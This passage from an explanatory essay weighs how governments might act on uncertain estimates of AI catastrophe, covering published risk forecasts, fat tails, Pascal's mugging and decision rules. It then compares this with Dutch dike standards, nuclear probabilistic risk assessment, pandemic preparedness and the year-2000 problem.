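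| AI experts, 2026 | Same | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe loss of power | No date | 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI Futures Project members | Extinction from misaligned AI | No date | 10–30% | Qubit |
| Kokotajlo | Catastrophe such as extinction | No date, on the current path | 70% | Sözcü |
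| AI Futures Project's worked example | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | During an 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% | Gan |

The survey and tournament figures are medians. The 75% is the starting assumption in Gan's model, not the group's forecast.

Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic. Public statements are often vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the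 chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. The same work cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The 2026 panel's estimate is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the two scenarios also differ in what AI can do in 2030. In the slow one it is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Much of the fivefold difference may come from whether such powerful AI exists at all, so the comparison does not measure the effect of reaching the same AI sooner.

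### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from them would probably give a very low risk, but that estimate would apply to today's AI, not to the systems people fear.

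Scientists can sometimes estimate a probability without past cases if they have a good theory. They can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. An AI catastrophe would depend on inventions and political choices, for which nobody has a comparable theory, so forecasters rely on intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the tournament's more worried AI experts and less worried superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of at least 100.

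Forecasters' track records might show whose intuition to trust, but so far they haven't. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Accuracy on those questions did not correlate significantly with views on long-run risk. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that actually occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. This weakens low estimates of catastrophe that rest on slow progress, but it doesn't show that powerful AI would be deadly.

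Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one who is perfect except for never going below 1%. If the questions ranged from near-impossible to near-certain, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of exposing the flaw with a common scoring rule. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the 1% was probably too high, since a correct 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Such a test could show that a forecaster generally exaggerates small risks, but not whether they are good at predicting AI.

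The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the choice of forecaster. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts, but it could still be large.

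Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor object that a democratic government should have more than a disputed guess to justify restricting people's freedom. They therefore reject limits on AI development and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid giving the risk some weight. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk that a catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans. At $10 million per life, a government that rejects the programme as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 34,000. It may instead doubt that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, but that is also an estimate. A reader of the essay makes the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase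 the danger. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities at least makes people accountable for their predictions.

The published numbers are too weak to justify an expensive restriction on their own, but their weakness is no evidence that the risk is small. People may also agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. In the tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of AI extinction differed about eightfold, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among several dangers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. Superforecasters surveyed after the tournament put nuclear risk first when they imagined dividing $50 billion from scratch.

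A government that does use the numbers has to decide how to combine them. The AI researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a few very high answers pulled it up. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But if a planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 20%, an expected-loss calculation should use the mean, about 10%. The spread still matters, because research showing which figure was right could change the decision completely.

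### Losses with no upper limit

Even a small uncertainty can complicate a decision if the worst possible losses are bad enough. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) with what he called the *dismal theorem*. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. With a risk aversion of 2, that unit becomes four times as valuable each time future consumption halves.

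Suppose the unit is worth 1 if nothing goes wrong, and there is a 1% chance that consumption halves. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, the possible disasters add 0.04, 0.016, 0.0064 and so on to the unit's value, or about 0.07 in total. If each is instead half as likely as the one before, the disasters add 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and so on, and the total has no limit.

A distribution is *fat-tailed* if outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. Weitzman pointed out that ignorance can make a distribution fat-tailed. People with little data don't know how much outcomes vary, and allowing for that makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would be under a bell curve with a known spread.

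Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. If there is a worst possible loss, the total is finite, but it depends heavily on where we assume that limit lies, and nobody has experienced conditions that extreme. In the fat-tailed example, the disasters add about 1.2 if consumption can halve at most five times, 41 if the limit is ten times, and 42,000 if it is twenty.

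William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under several strong conditions. The tail must be very fat, and society must be unable to learn about the danger and act in time. The value of extra consumption must also grow without limit as people approach having nothing. People with such preferences would pay almost anything to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin, which real people don't do.

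The condition about learning may be easier to meet for AI than for the climate, since rapid progress leaves less time to notice a danger and respond. But the possible loss is limited if each life has a finite value. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so eliminating a 1-in-a-million chance of that would be worth $3.4 billion. The limit almost disappears if the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future.

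### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks the philosopher Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a magical reward the next day. Suppose Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at 1 in 10 quadrillion. If the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, the expected gain is 100 days, worth far more than the wallet. If Pascal thought the chance was even lower, the mugger could make up for it by promising more days.

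In philosophy, *fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome is better than any guaranteed, finite good. Almost everyone finds this absurd, but it is hard to reject. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life and can repeatedly swap their ticket for one that offers ten times as many years but is 99.9% as likely to win. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 swaps the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10²¹.

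Someone who accepts every swap faces almost certain death, and would have to give the mugger the wallet. Refusing at some point avoids this, but it means turning down a slightly lower chance of winning, however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. One way to justify it is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. But then the value of saving a life can depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, since their happiness may already have used up much of the limit.

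Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold creates a different problem, because many small risks can add up to one well above the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a regulator would ignore a 1-in-a-million annual chance of meltdown at each of a thousand reactors, although together they have about a 0.1% chance of a meltdown every year. The last option is to accept each swap while still preferring the first ticket to the last. Someone with these circular preferences could be led through the swaps and back to the first ticket by a trader who charges for each trade.

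Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that these consequences are harder to accept than fanaticism. Others would rather accept one of them than give the mugger the wallet. Every option has drawbacks, so rejecting the mugger's offer doesn't by itself show which rule a government should use instead.

### Whether AI risk belongs in this class

Narayanan and Kapoor liken treating extinction as almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent all future lives, to Pascal's wager. The wager holds that even a minute chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. But the probabilities people usually give for AI catastrophe are not minute. The panel's 2% for slow progress is 1 in 50, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is about 1 in 260. Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention also doesn't depend on the value of future generations.

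Some estimates are much lower. Hadshar lists one of 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) for extinction by 2120, and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1 in a million. Even these are far higher than the mugger's odds.

A decision also depends on how much the action would change the probability, which may be very little. At the break-even point calculated earlier, $10 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. If the effect is proportional, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 65 billion. Such a donation isn't fanatical, because a million of them would together have a noticeable effect, whereas handing the mugger a million wallets would not make his story any more likely. People accept the same logic when they wear a seat belt on a short drive, where their chance of dying is well below one in a million. An argument for AI safety becomes fanatical if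 it relies on multiplying a one-in-a-trillion chance by trillions of trillions of future lives.

### Choosing without a precise probability

The main difficulty with AI is that the probability of catastrophe is unknown, so decision rules that need less precise estimates may help more than a solution to Pascal's mugging. Suppose a government can keep its current policy, require safeguards such as inspections and outside tests, or join a long international halt. The losses below are invented figures, in trillions of dollars. If each life is valued at $10 million, 100 million deaths count as a loss of $1,000 trillion.

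| Policy | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous but controllable | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 30 | 800 |
| Halt | 200 | 200 | 700 |

The halt gives up most of AI's benefits. It also does little to prevent the damage from hard-to-control AI, because some developers continue in secret.

*Maximin* is the rule of picking the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it favors the halt, since 700 is less than 800 or 1,000, and it would do so even if the chance of hard-to-control AI were one in a billion. The result also depends on which possibilities the government lists. For example, maximin would favor safeguards if the government also listed a $900 trillion pandemic that could happen under a halt but that AI would prevent under safeguards.

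The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a more moderate rule in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his catastrophe version of the precautionary principle, regulators should take special precautions against a potential catastrophe even if they can't reliably estimate its probability. But they should also weigh what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create, and the rule leaves them to judge when these are too great. Safeguards that cost $2 trillion are easily justified under this rule. A halt costing $200 trillion, more than a year and a half of world output, probably isn't, given how little of the worst damage it prevents.

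*Robust decision-making* goes further by testing policies against many possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts look for the conditions in which each policy fails, revise the policies, and test them again. They often measure failure by *regret*, which is how much more a policy loses in a given future than the best policy for that future. For example, if AI turns out to be hard to control, safeguards have a regret of 100, because they lose 800 and a halt, the best policy in that future, loses 700.

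The next table applies all the rules. In the rows with a 0.2% or 10% chance of danger, controllable and hard-to-control AI are equally likely. In the 70% row, which resembles Kokotajlo's estimate, all of the danger is assumed to come from hard-to-control AI.

| Rule | Carry on | Safeguards | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, 0.2% chance of danger | 1.3 | 2.8 | 200.5 | Carry on |
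| Expected loss, 10% chance of danger | 65 | 43 | 225 | Safeguards |
| Expected loss, 70% chance of danger | 700 | 561 | 550 | Halt |
| Maximin (largest loss) | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | Halt |
| Sunstein's principle | No precaution | Cheap precaution | Very costly precaution | Safeguards |
| Robust decision-making (largest regret) | 300 | 100 | 200 | Safeguards |

If the two kinds of danger are equally likely, safeguards have the lowest expected loss whenever the total chance of danger exceeds about 0.8%. The superforecasters and the 2026 experts could therefore support the same policy despite their different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. A halt is the best choice only if the probability of hard-to-control AI reaches roughly two thirds, so someone who agrees with Kokotajlo has a reason to disagree with both groups.

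These results depend on how well a halt would work. If it cut the loss from hard-to-control AI to $300 trillion instead of $700 trillion, the largest regret would be $500 trillion for safeguards and $200 trillion for the halt, so a planner who minimises the largest regret would switch to the halt. A planner who minimises expected loss and sees a 10% chance of danger would still choose safeguards. Sunstein's principle could support either policy, depending on whether regulators thought $200 trillion was too much to pay for a halt that worked.

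Narayanan and Kapoor's test is stricter than robustness. Safeguards lose $2 trillion if AI is harmless, so they fail the test in this example unless they also bring benefits such as better protection against hackers. Carrying on passes the test, even though it loses $270 trillion more than safeguards if AI is dangerous but controllable.

Robust decision-making also allows a government to change course. The government could start with safeguards and agree in advance what evidence would trigger a halt, such as repeated failures to control models in tests. It would need to build the means of verifying a halt before that evidence appeared.

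## How flood, nuclear and pandemic planners prepare for rare disasters

Governments have long had to decide how much to spend on protection from disasters that may not happen for centuries. Dutch flood planners can calculate an answer because they have more than a hundred years of reliable sea-level records. Nuclear regulators have seen only a few serious accidents, so they estimate the risk by looking at which parts of a reactor might fail. Pandemic planners don't know which disease will come next, and they usually get much less money than expert panels recommend.

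### A formula for the height of a dike

In February 1953 a storm surge broke dikes in 67 places in the south-western Netherlands, killing more than 1,800 people and causing damage worth about 10% of the country's GDP. Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to hold back the highest flood on record, but the 1953 flood was far higher. The government appointed a Delta Commission to prevent another such disaster, and mathematicians in Amsterdam calculated how high the commission should make the dikes. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956) concluded that a country should keep raising a dike until the next metre costs as much as the damage it averts.

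In its simplest form, the rule follows from five steps:

1. Higher floods are rarer. If the yearly chance of a flood is now p₀, raising the dike by X metres cuts it to p = p₀e^(−αX), where α is the decay rate.
2. If a flood would cause damage V, the expected loss is pV a year.
3. At a discount rate of δ, all future losses together have a present value of pV/δ. This is the sum that, if invested at that rate, would cover the expected loss every year.
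4. Raising the dike slightly further reduces this sum at a rate of αpV/δ per metre and costs k per metre.
5. The total cost is lowest when the two are equal, so the best yearly flood probability is p = δk/(αV).

Suppose the discount rate is 2%, a metre of dike costs €1 billion, the decay rate is 3 per metre and a flood would cause €50 billion of damage. The best flood probability is then 0.02 × 1 / (3 × 50), or about 1 in 7,500 a year. If the present dike has a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year, the country should raise it by 1.44 metres:

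| Dike raised by | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost | Present value of flood losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 100 | €0 | €25 billion | €25 billion |
| 0.5 m | 1 in 450 | €0.5 billion | €5.6 billion | €6.1 billion |
| 1 m | 1 in 2,000 | €1 billion | €1.2 billion | €2.2 billion |
| 1.44 m | 1 in 7,500 | €1.44 billion | €0.33 billion | €1.77 billion |
| 2 m | 1 in 40,000 | €2 billion | €0.06 billion | €2.06 billion |

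The first half-metre averts more than €19 billion of expected losses. Going from 1.44 metres to 2 metres costs €560 million and averts only about €270 million.

Building a dike too low costs more than building it too high. In this example, building half a metre below the best height raises the total cost by about €660 million, while building half a metre above it adds €240 million. Errors in the damage estimate have less effect on the best height. If a flood would do twice as much damage, the best flood probability halves, but the best height rises by only 23 centimetres.

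### How van Dantzig dealt with uncertain inputs

Nobody had measured a 1-in-10,000-year flood, so van Dantzig had to extrapolate. High tides at Hook of Holland between 1888 and 1937 closely fitted an exponential curve, which he extended to much rarer floods. The records showed no sign of an upper limit. The highest floods tended to lie above the curve, which suggested that an unusual type of storm had caused them. When his colleagues analysed only storms that had followed similar paths, the extra height needed to halve the chance of a flood rose from 21 to 25 centimetres.

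Van Dantzig also had to guess how quickly the dikes would sink relative to the sea (about 70 centimetres a century), how fast the country would get richer, and what interest rate would apply over several centuries. He assumed the worst realistic value for every input, which gave a dike height of 6.73 metres, compared with 4.25 metres at the time. He thought it rather pessimistic to assume everything would turn out badly at once, and considered about 6 metres safe enough.

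The pessimistic calculation doubled the damage estimate to allow for deaths and other losses that are hard to price. Van Dantzig thought the responsible authorities should choose this multiplier, because no scientific method could determine it. He also doubted that expected loss was a good guide for disasters so rare that a country cannot count on good and bad luck averaging out. A large enough flood might leave the country without the resources to reclaim its land, and the loss would then far exceed anything the formula assumes.

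### Why the flood probability should keep falling

The formula contained a mistake that went unnoticed for decades. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, points out that van Dantzig restored each dike to the same flood probability after every round of work. As a country gets richer, a flood destroys more, so the same probability means a growing expected loss. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to keep the expected yearly loss within fixed limits, so the flood probability should halve if the potential damage doubles.

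Van Dantzig also didn't address when to build. Every dike project has fixed costs, such as planning and moving equipment, so large improvements at long intervals cost less than small ones every year. The flood probability drops sharply after each project, then gradually increases as the sea rises and the land sinks.

A project can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be worth postponing. If a €1 billion project would be equally good next year and the discount rate is 2%, waiting a year saves about €20 million. The country should start now only if the project would avert at least that much expected loss in its first year. Eijgenraam also recalculated van Dantzig's figures for Central Holland, the most populous and valuable protected area. Flood risk had grown over fifty years as in the pessimistic scenario, and the chosen safety level appeared too low.

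### How the Netherlands set its current standards

The Delta Commission calculated that the optimal flood probability for Central Holland was about 1 in 125,000 a year, but it recommended dikes that could safely withstand a water level that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the commission considered the analysis very uncertain, expected the dikes to be stronger than their design required, and thought an actual flood would not cause the maximum damage.

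In many places, the dikes had less extra strength than expected. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) reports that estimated flood probabilities are on average two to five times higher than the legal standards suggested. One reason is that engineers had underestimated *piping*, in which water washes sand out from under a dike until the dike collapses.

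Other regions' standards were based on less analysis. The commission set those for the rest of the coast by comparing potential damage with that in Central Holland, without considering the cost of protection. A later committee considered only two standards for the rivers, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dike work had spoiled the landscape. In 1995 the Rhine and Meuse rose to the tops of some dikes, and the authorities evacuated more than 250,000 people. The dikes held, but the near miss led the government to speed up repairs and revise its estimates of extreme river flows.

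In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion, without comparing costs with benefits. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* made that comparison and found that only three regions needed stricter standards, which would save about €7.8 billion. In 2012 the government accepted this as a basis for legislation.

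Three areas from Kind's study show why a uniform increase would have been wasteful:

| Protected area | Flood damage in 2050 | Cost of cutting flood probability tenfold | Damage divided by cost | Best yearly flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam (14-3) | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe (43) | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen (50) | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

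A flood in Zutphen would cause less than a tenth of the damage of one in the Betuwe, yet Zutphen should have more than three times the protection because its dikes are so cheap to improve. Across all the areas, Kind found that the best standard is roughly one flood in 38 × (damage divided by cost) years. Van Dantzig's simple formula gives a multiplier of 42 at the Dutch discount rate of 5.5%. The two multipliers are close partly by luck, since the simple formula leaves out growth. But *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* also finds that an adapted version of Van Dantzig's method agrees well with the modern results for 73 stretches of dike.

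The exact numbers are uncertain. If the best estimate for an area is 1 in 2,000, Kind's 80% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. In the coastal example, that whole interval corresponds to a difference of about 54 centimetres in dike height. The ranking of areas is much more reliable, so the government can be fairly sure where to spend first even if it doesn't know exactly how much protection is best.

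The standards that took effect in 2017 combine this economic analysis with two other tests, according to the handbook of ENW, a Dutch network of flood-protection experts:

- **A minimum for everyone.** Nobody behind a main dike should have a yearly chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000. If a flood would kill 10% of the people who stay and nobody can leave in time, its probability must not exceed 1 in 10,000. If 90% can leave, 1 in 1,000 is enough.
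- **Costs and benefits.** The calculation values each death at €6.7 million and uses the damage expected in 2050.
- **Very large death tolls.** Six of the 234 stretches of dike have stricter standards because a flood there could kill unusually many people.

The law applies the stricter of the first two tests, and in about a third of cases that is the minimum for everyone. The Netherlands therefore spends some money on basic protection for people in thinly populated areas, even though spending it elsewhere would reduce expected loss more.

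### What the dikes cost in 2026

Most main flood defences do not yet meet the standards, according to the Delta Programme, the government's long-term water plan. About 80% of the 9 million people behind these defences had the minimum protection in 2020, and the programme expects only about 82% to have it by 2029. The work may involve 2,000 kilometres of dikes by 2050. Water authorities have improved or declared safe 219 kilometres since 2014 and plan to complete another 887 by 2036, which would leave about 900 for the remaining 14 years.

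The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that all the programme's measures from 2015 to 2050 will cost about €38 billion, while the expected budget is €29 billion. In September 2026 Co Verdaas, the official in charge, said that Dutch spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation must rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Even that would not prevent all damage, and Verdaas also wants extra protection for hospitals and power installations.

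### Estimating accidents that have hardly ever happened

In the early 1970s, American nuclear regulators had no record of meltdowns to extrapolate from. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large use of *probabilistic risk assessment* for nuclear power.

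The method uses *event trees*, which start with something going wrong and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once every 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each with a 1-in-50 chance of failing. If both fail, the crew has a 4-in-5 chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. These figures are invented, and they give three outcomes:

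| Generators | Power restored in time? | Outcome | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Safe | About 1 in 20 |
| Both fail | Yes | Safe | 1 in 62,500 |
| Both fail | No | Core damage | 1 in 250,000 |

Engineers use a *fault tree* to work out the chance that each system fails, tracing the failure back to possible causes such as a dead battery or a closed fuel valve. They repeat the analysis for fires, broken pipes and other starting events. They then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end with damaged fuel to get the *core-damage frequency*, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

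The example's weakest assumption is that the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the frequency of core damage rises from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 43,000.

Such a common cause led to the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut off outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators. The plant's owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres, although its staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami might exceed 15 metres. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running, and operators used it to keep two of the plant's six reactors safe.

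### Safety goals and the accident record

Under safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either the risk of accidental death for people living close by or the risk of fatal cancer for people in the wider area. If an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident is 1 in 2,000, the accident goal allows a further 1 in 2 million. Since these risks are hard to calculate, regulators also use simpler benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large, early release of radiation.

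The American goals limit individuals' risk of death, which leaves out much of the harm an accident can do. Radiation from Fukushima killed few people, if any, but more than 150,000 people left their homes, and the Japanese government has estimated the cost at over 20 trillion yen. The Dutch cost-benefit analysis would include such losses.

Rasmussen's team estimated that an American reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage each year. Commercial reactors around the world have since run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and five have suffered major core damage: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima. That is one damaged reactor per 4,000 years of operation, or one accident per 6,700 years if the three Fukushima reactors count as a single accident.

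This comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate was too optimistic for the world's reactors. If the true frequency were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more separate accidents would still be about 8%. Chernobyl also had a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team did not study. American reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 5,000 years with one meltdown, and at the same frequency the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22%. Even for one of the most closely studied technologies, experience can expose only large errors in the estimates.

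A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis had reached a similar view in 1978. It could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought he had greatly understated their uncertainty. The committee still recommended using his method more widely because it showed which failures deserved the most attention. Rasmussen's study had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and both played a part at Three Mile Island.

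Regulators could also have learned more from near misses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and the crew found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with their reactor at nearly full power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now reviews such events systematically and estimates how close each one came to damaging a core.

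### What pandemic panels asked for and what they got

Estimating the chance of the next pandemic is harder still, but expert panels have repeatedly concluded that governments spend too little. In *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine put the expected loss from pandemics at about $60 billion a year and recommended spending another $4.5 billion a year on health systems, research and emergency response. That spending would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 7.5%. Governments had provided nowhere near this much when Covid-19 appeared. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the pandemic would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024.

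Later proposals were larger. In 2021, a panel for the G20 group of large economies recommended that governments add at least $15 billion a year in international funding for five years. In 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year, including $10.5 billion in new international aid. That year, President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years for American preparedness, but Congress did not approve it.

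The main new source of international money is the Pandemic Fund, which opened in 2022. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. That is about 3% of what the G20 panel called for over two years, although governments also pay for preparedness in other ways.

Funding then fell. International aid for health dropped by about a fifth in 2025, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The American government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

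### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Many experts had considered it one of the best-prepared countries before Covid-19. The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, so more money alone would not have been enough.

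In its 2017 public risk register, the UK government warned that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people, but it expected an outbreak of any other new disease to kill at most about 100. Covid-19 killed more than 225,000 people in the UK. The government had also spent £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which doesn't work against coronaviruses.

The strategy assumed that a new virus would inevitably spread, so officials planned mainly to cope with the deaths and gave little thought to preventing them. They had no system for testing and tracing large numbers of people, and they had not examined what a lockdown would do to schools or the economy. South Korea had built up its testing and tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and could use both against Covid-19 within weeks.

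The UK had received warnings from exercises in 2016. One simulated a MERS outbreak and identified the need for quarantine and contact tracing. Another tested the response to influenza and produced 22 recommendations. Officials had completed only eight of them by June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to plan for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The inquiry recommended a single strategy for all civil emergencies, a full pandemic exercise at least every three years, and an independent body to check on preparations.

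Planners had some reason to focus on influenza, because it had caused the worst pandemics of the previous century. But suppose influenza drugs would cut deaths by 40% in an influenza pandemic and do nothing in any other, while a testing system would cut them by 25% in both. If all pandemics would be equally deadly without these measures, the drugs are the better choice only if there is more than a 62.5% chance that the next pandemic will be influenza. The British plan made sense only if officials were very confident that it would be, and they had little basis for that confidence.

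### Vaccinating against a pandemic that never came

Governments can also do too much. In early 1976, an influenza virus that normally infects pigs infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one that had caused the deadly 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American.

Vaccinations began in October. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government stopped the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies found roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in total. Around 30 patients died. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix.

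The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised experts for relying too heavily on theories with little evidence. They also thought officials had committed too early. The government could have manufactured the vaccine in the spring and decided later whether to use it, but it decided to do both at once and never specified what evidence would change the decision.

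An invented example shows what that flexibility would have been worth. Suppose vaccinating everyone in advance would save 50,000 lives in a pandemic, while storing the vaccine until the next outbreak would save 40,000. If the side effects of mass vaccination would kill 30 people, vaccinating early saves more lives when the chance of a pandemic is above about 0.3%.

In March, experts could reasonably have put the chance above that level. By October, after six months without further spread, the chance was much lower and the case for waiting was stronger. The calculation leaves out the cost of the campaign and the damage to public trust, both of which are reasons to store the vaccine.

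### Why voters reward relief more than preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied the politics of underspending by comparing federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after disasters, but not for spending on preparedness.

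Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about 6% of the total. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

The $15 is an uncertain average, and the next dollar might save less because governments may have funded the best projects first. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, estimated in 2019 that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save about $6 per dollar. Even a $6 return would justify considerably more spending, unless returns fall very quickly.

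Politicians have little to gain from preparedness because its benefits usually arrive after they have left office. If a county has a 5% chance of a major flood each year, there is an 81% chance that none will occur during a president's four-year term. Voters who favour relief over preparedness aren't necessarily irrational, because they can see a relief payment but may be unable to tell a useful flood barrier from a favour to a construction company.

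The Netherlands partly protects its dikes from this problem. Its flood standards are law, and managers must report every 12 years on whether each stretch complies. Regional water authorities levy their own taxes and, according to ENW, split the cost of strengthening the main defences equally with the central government. The reports make it hard for politicians to hide that a dike has failed its test, though they can still underfund the work, as the gap in the Delta Programme's budget shows.

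### Whether the year-2000 problem was real

Planners who prevent a disaster may struggle to prove that it would have happened. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared failures in banks, power grids and hospitals, and the research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

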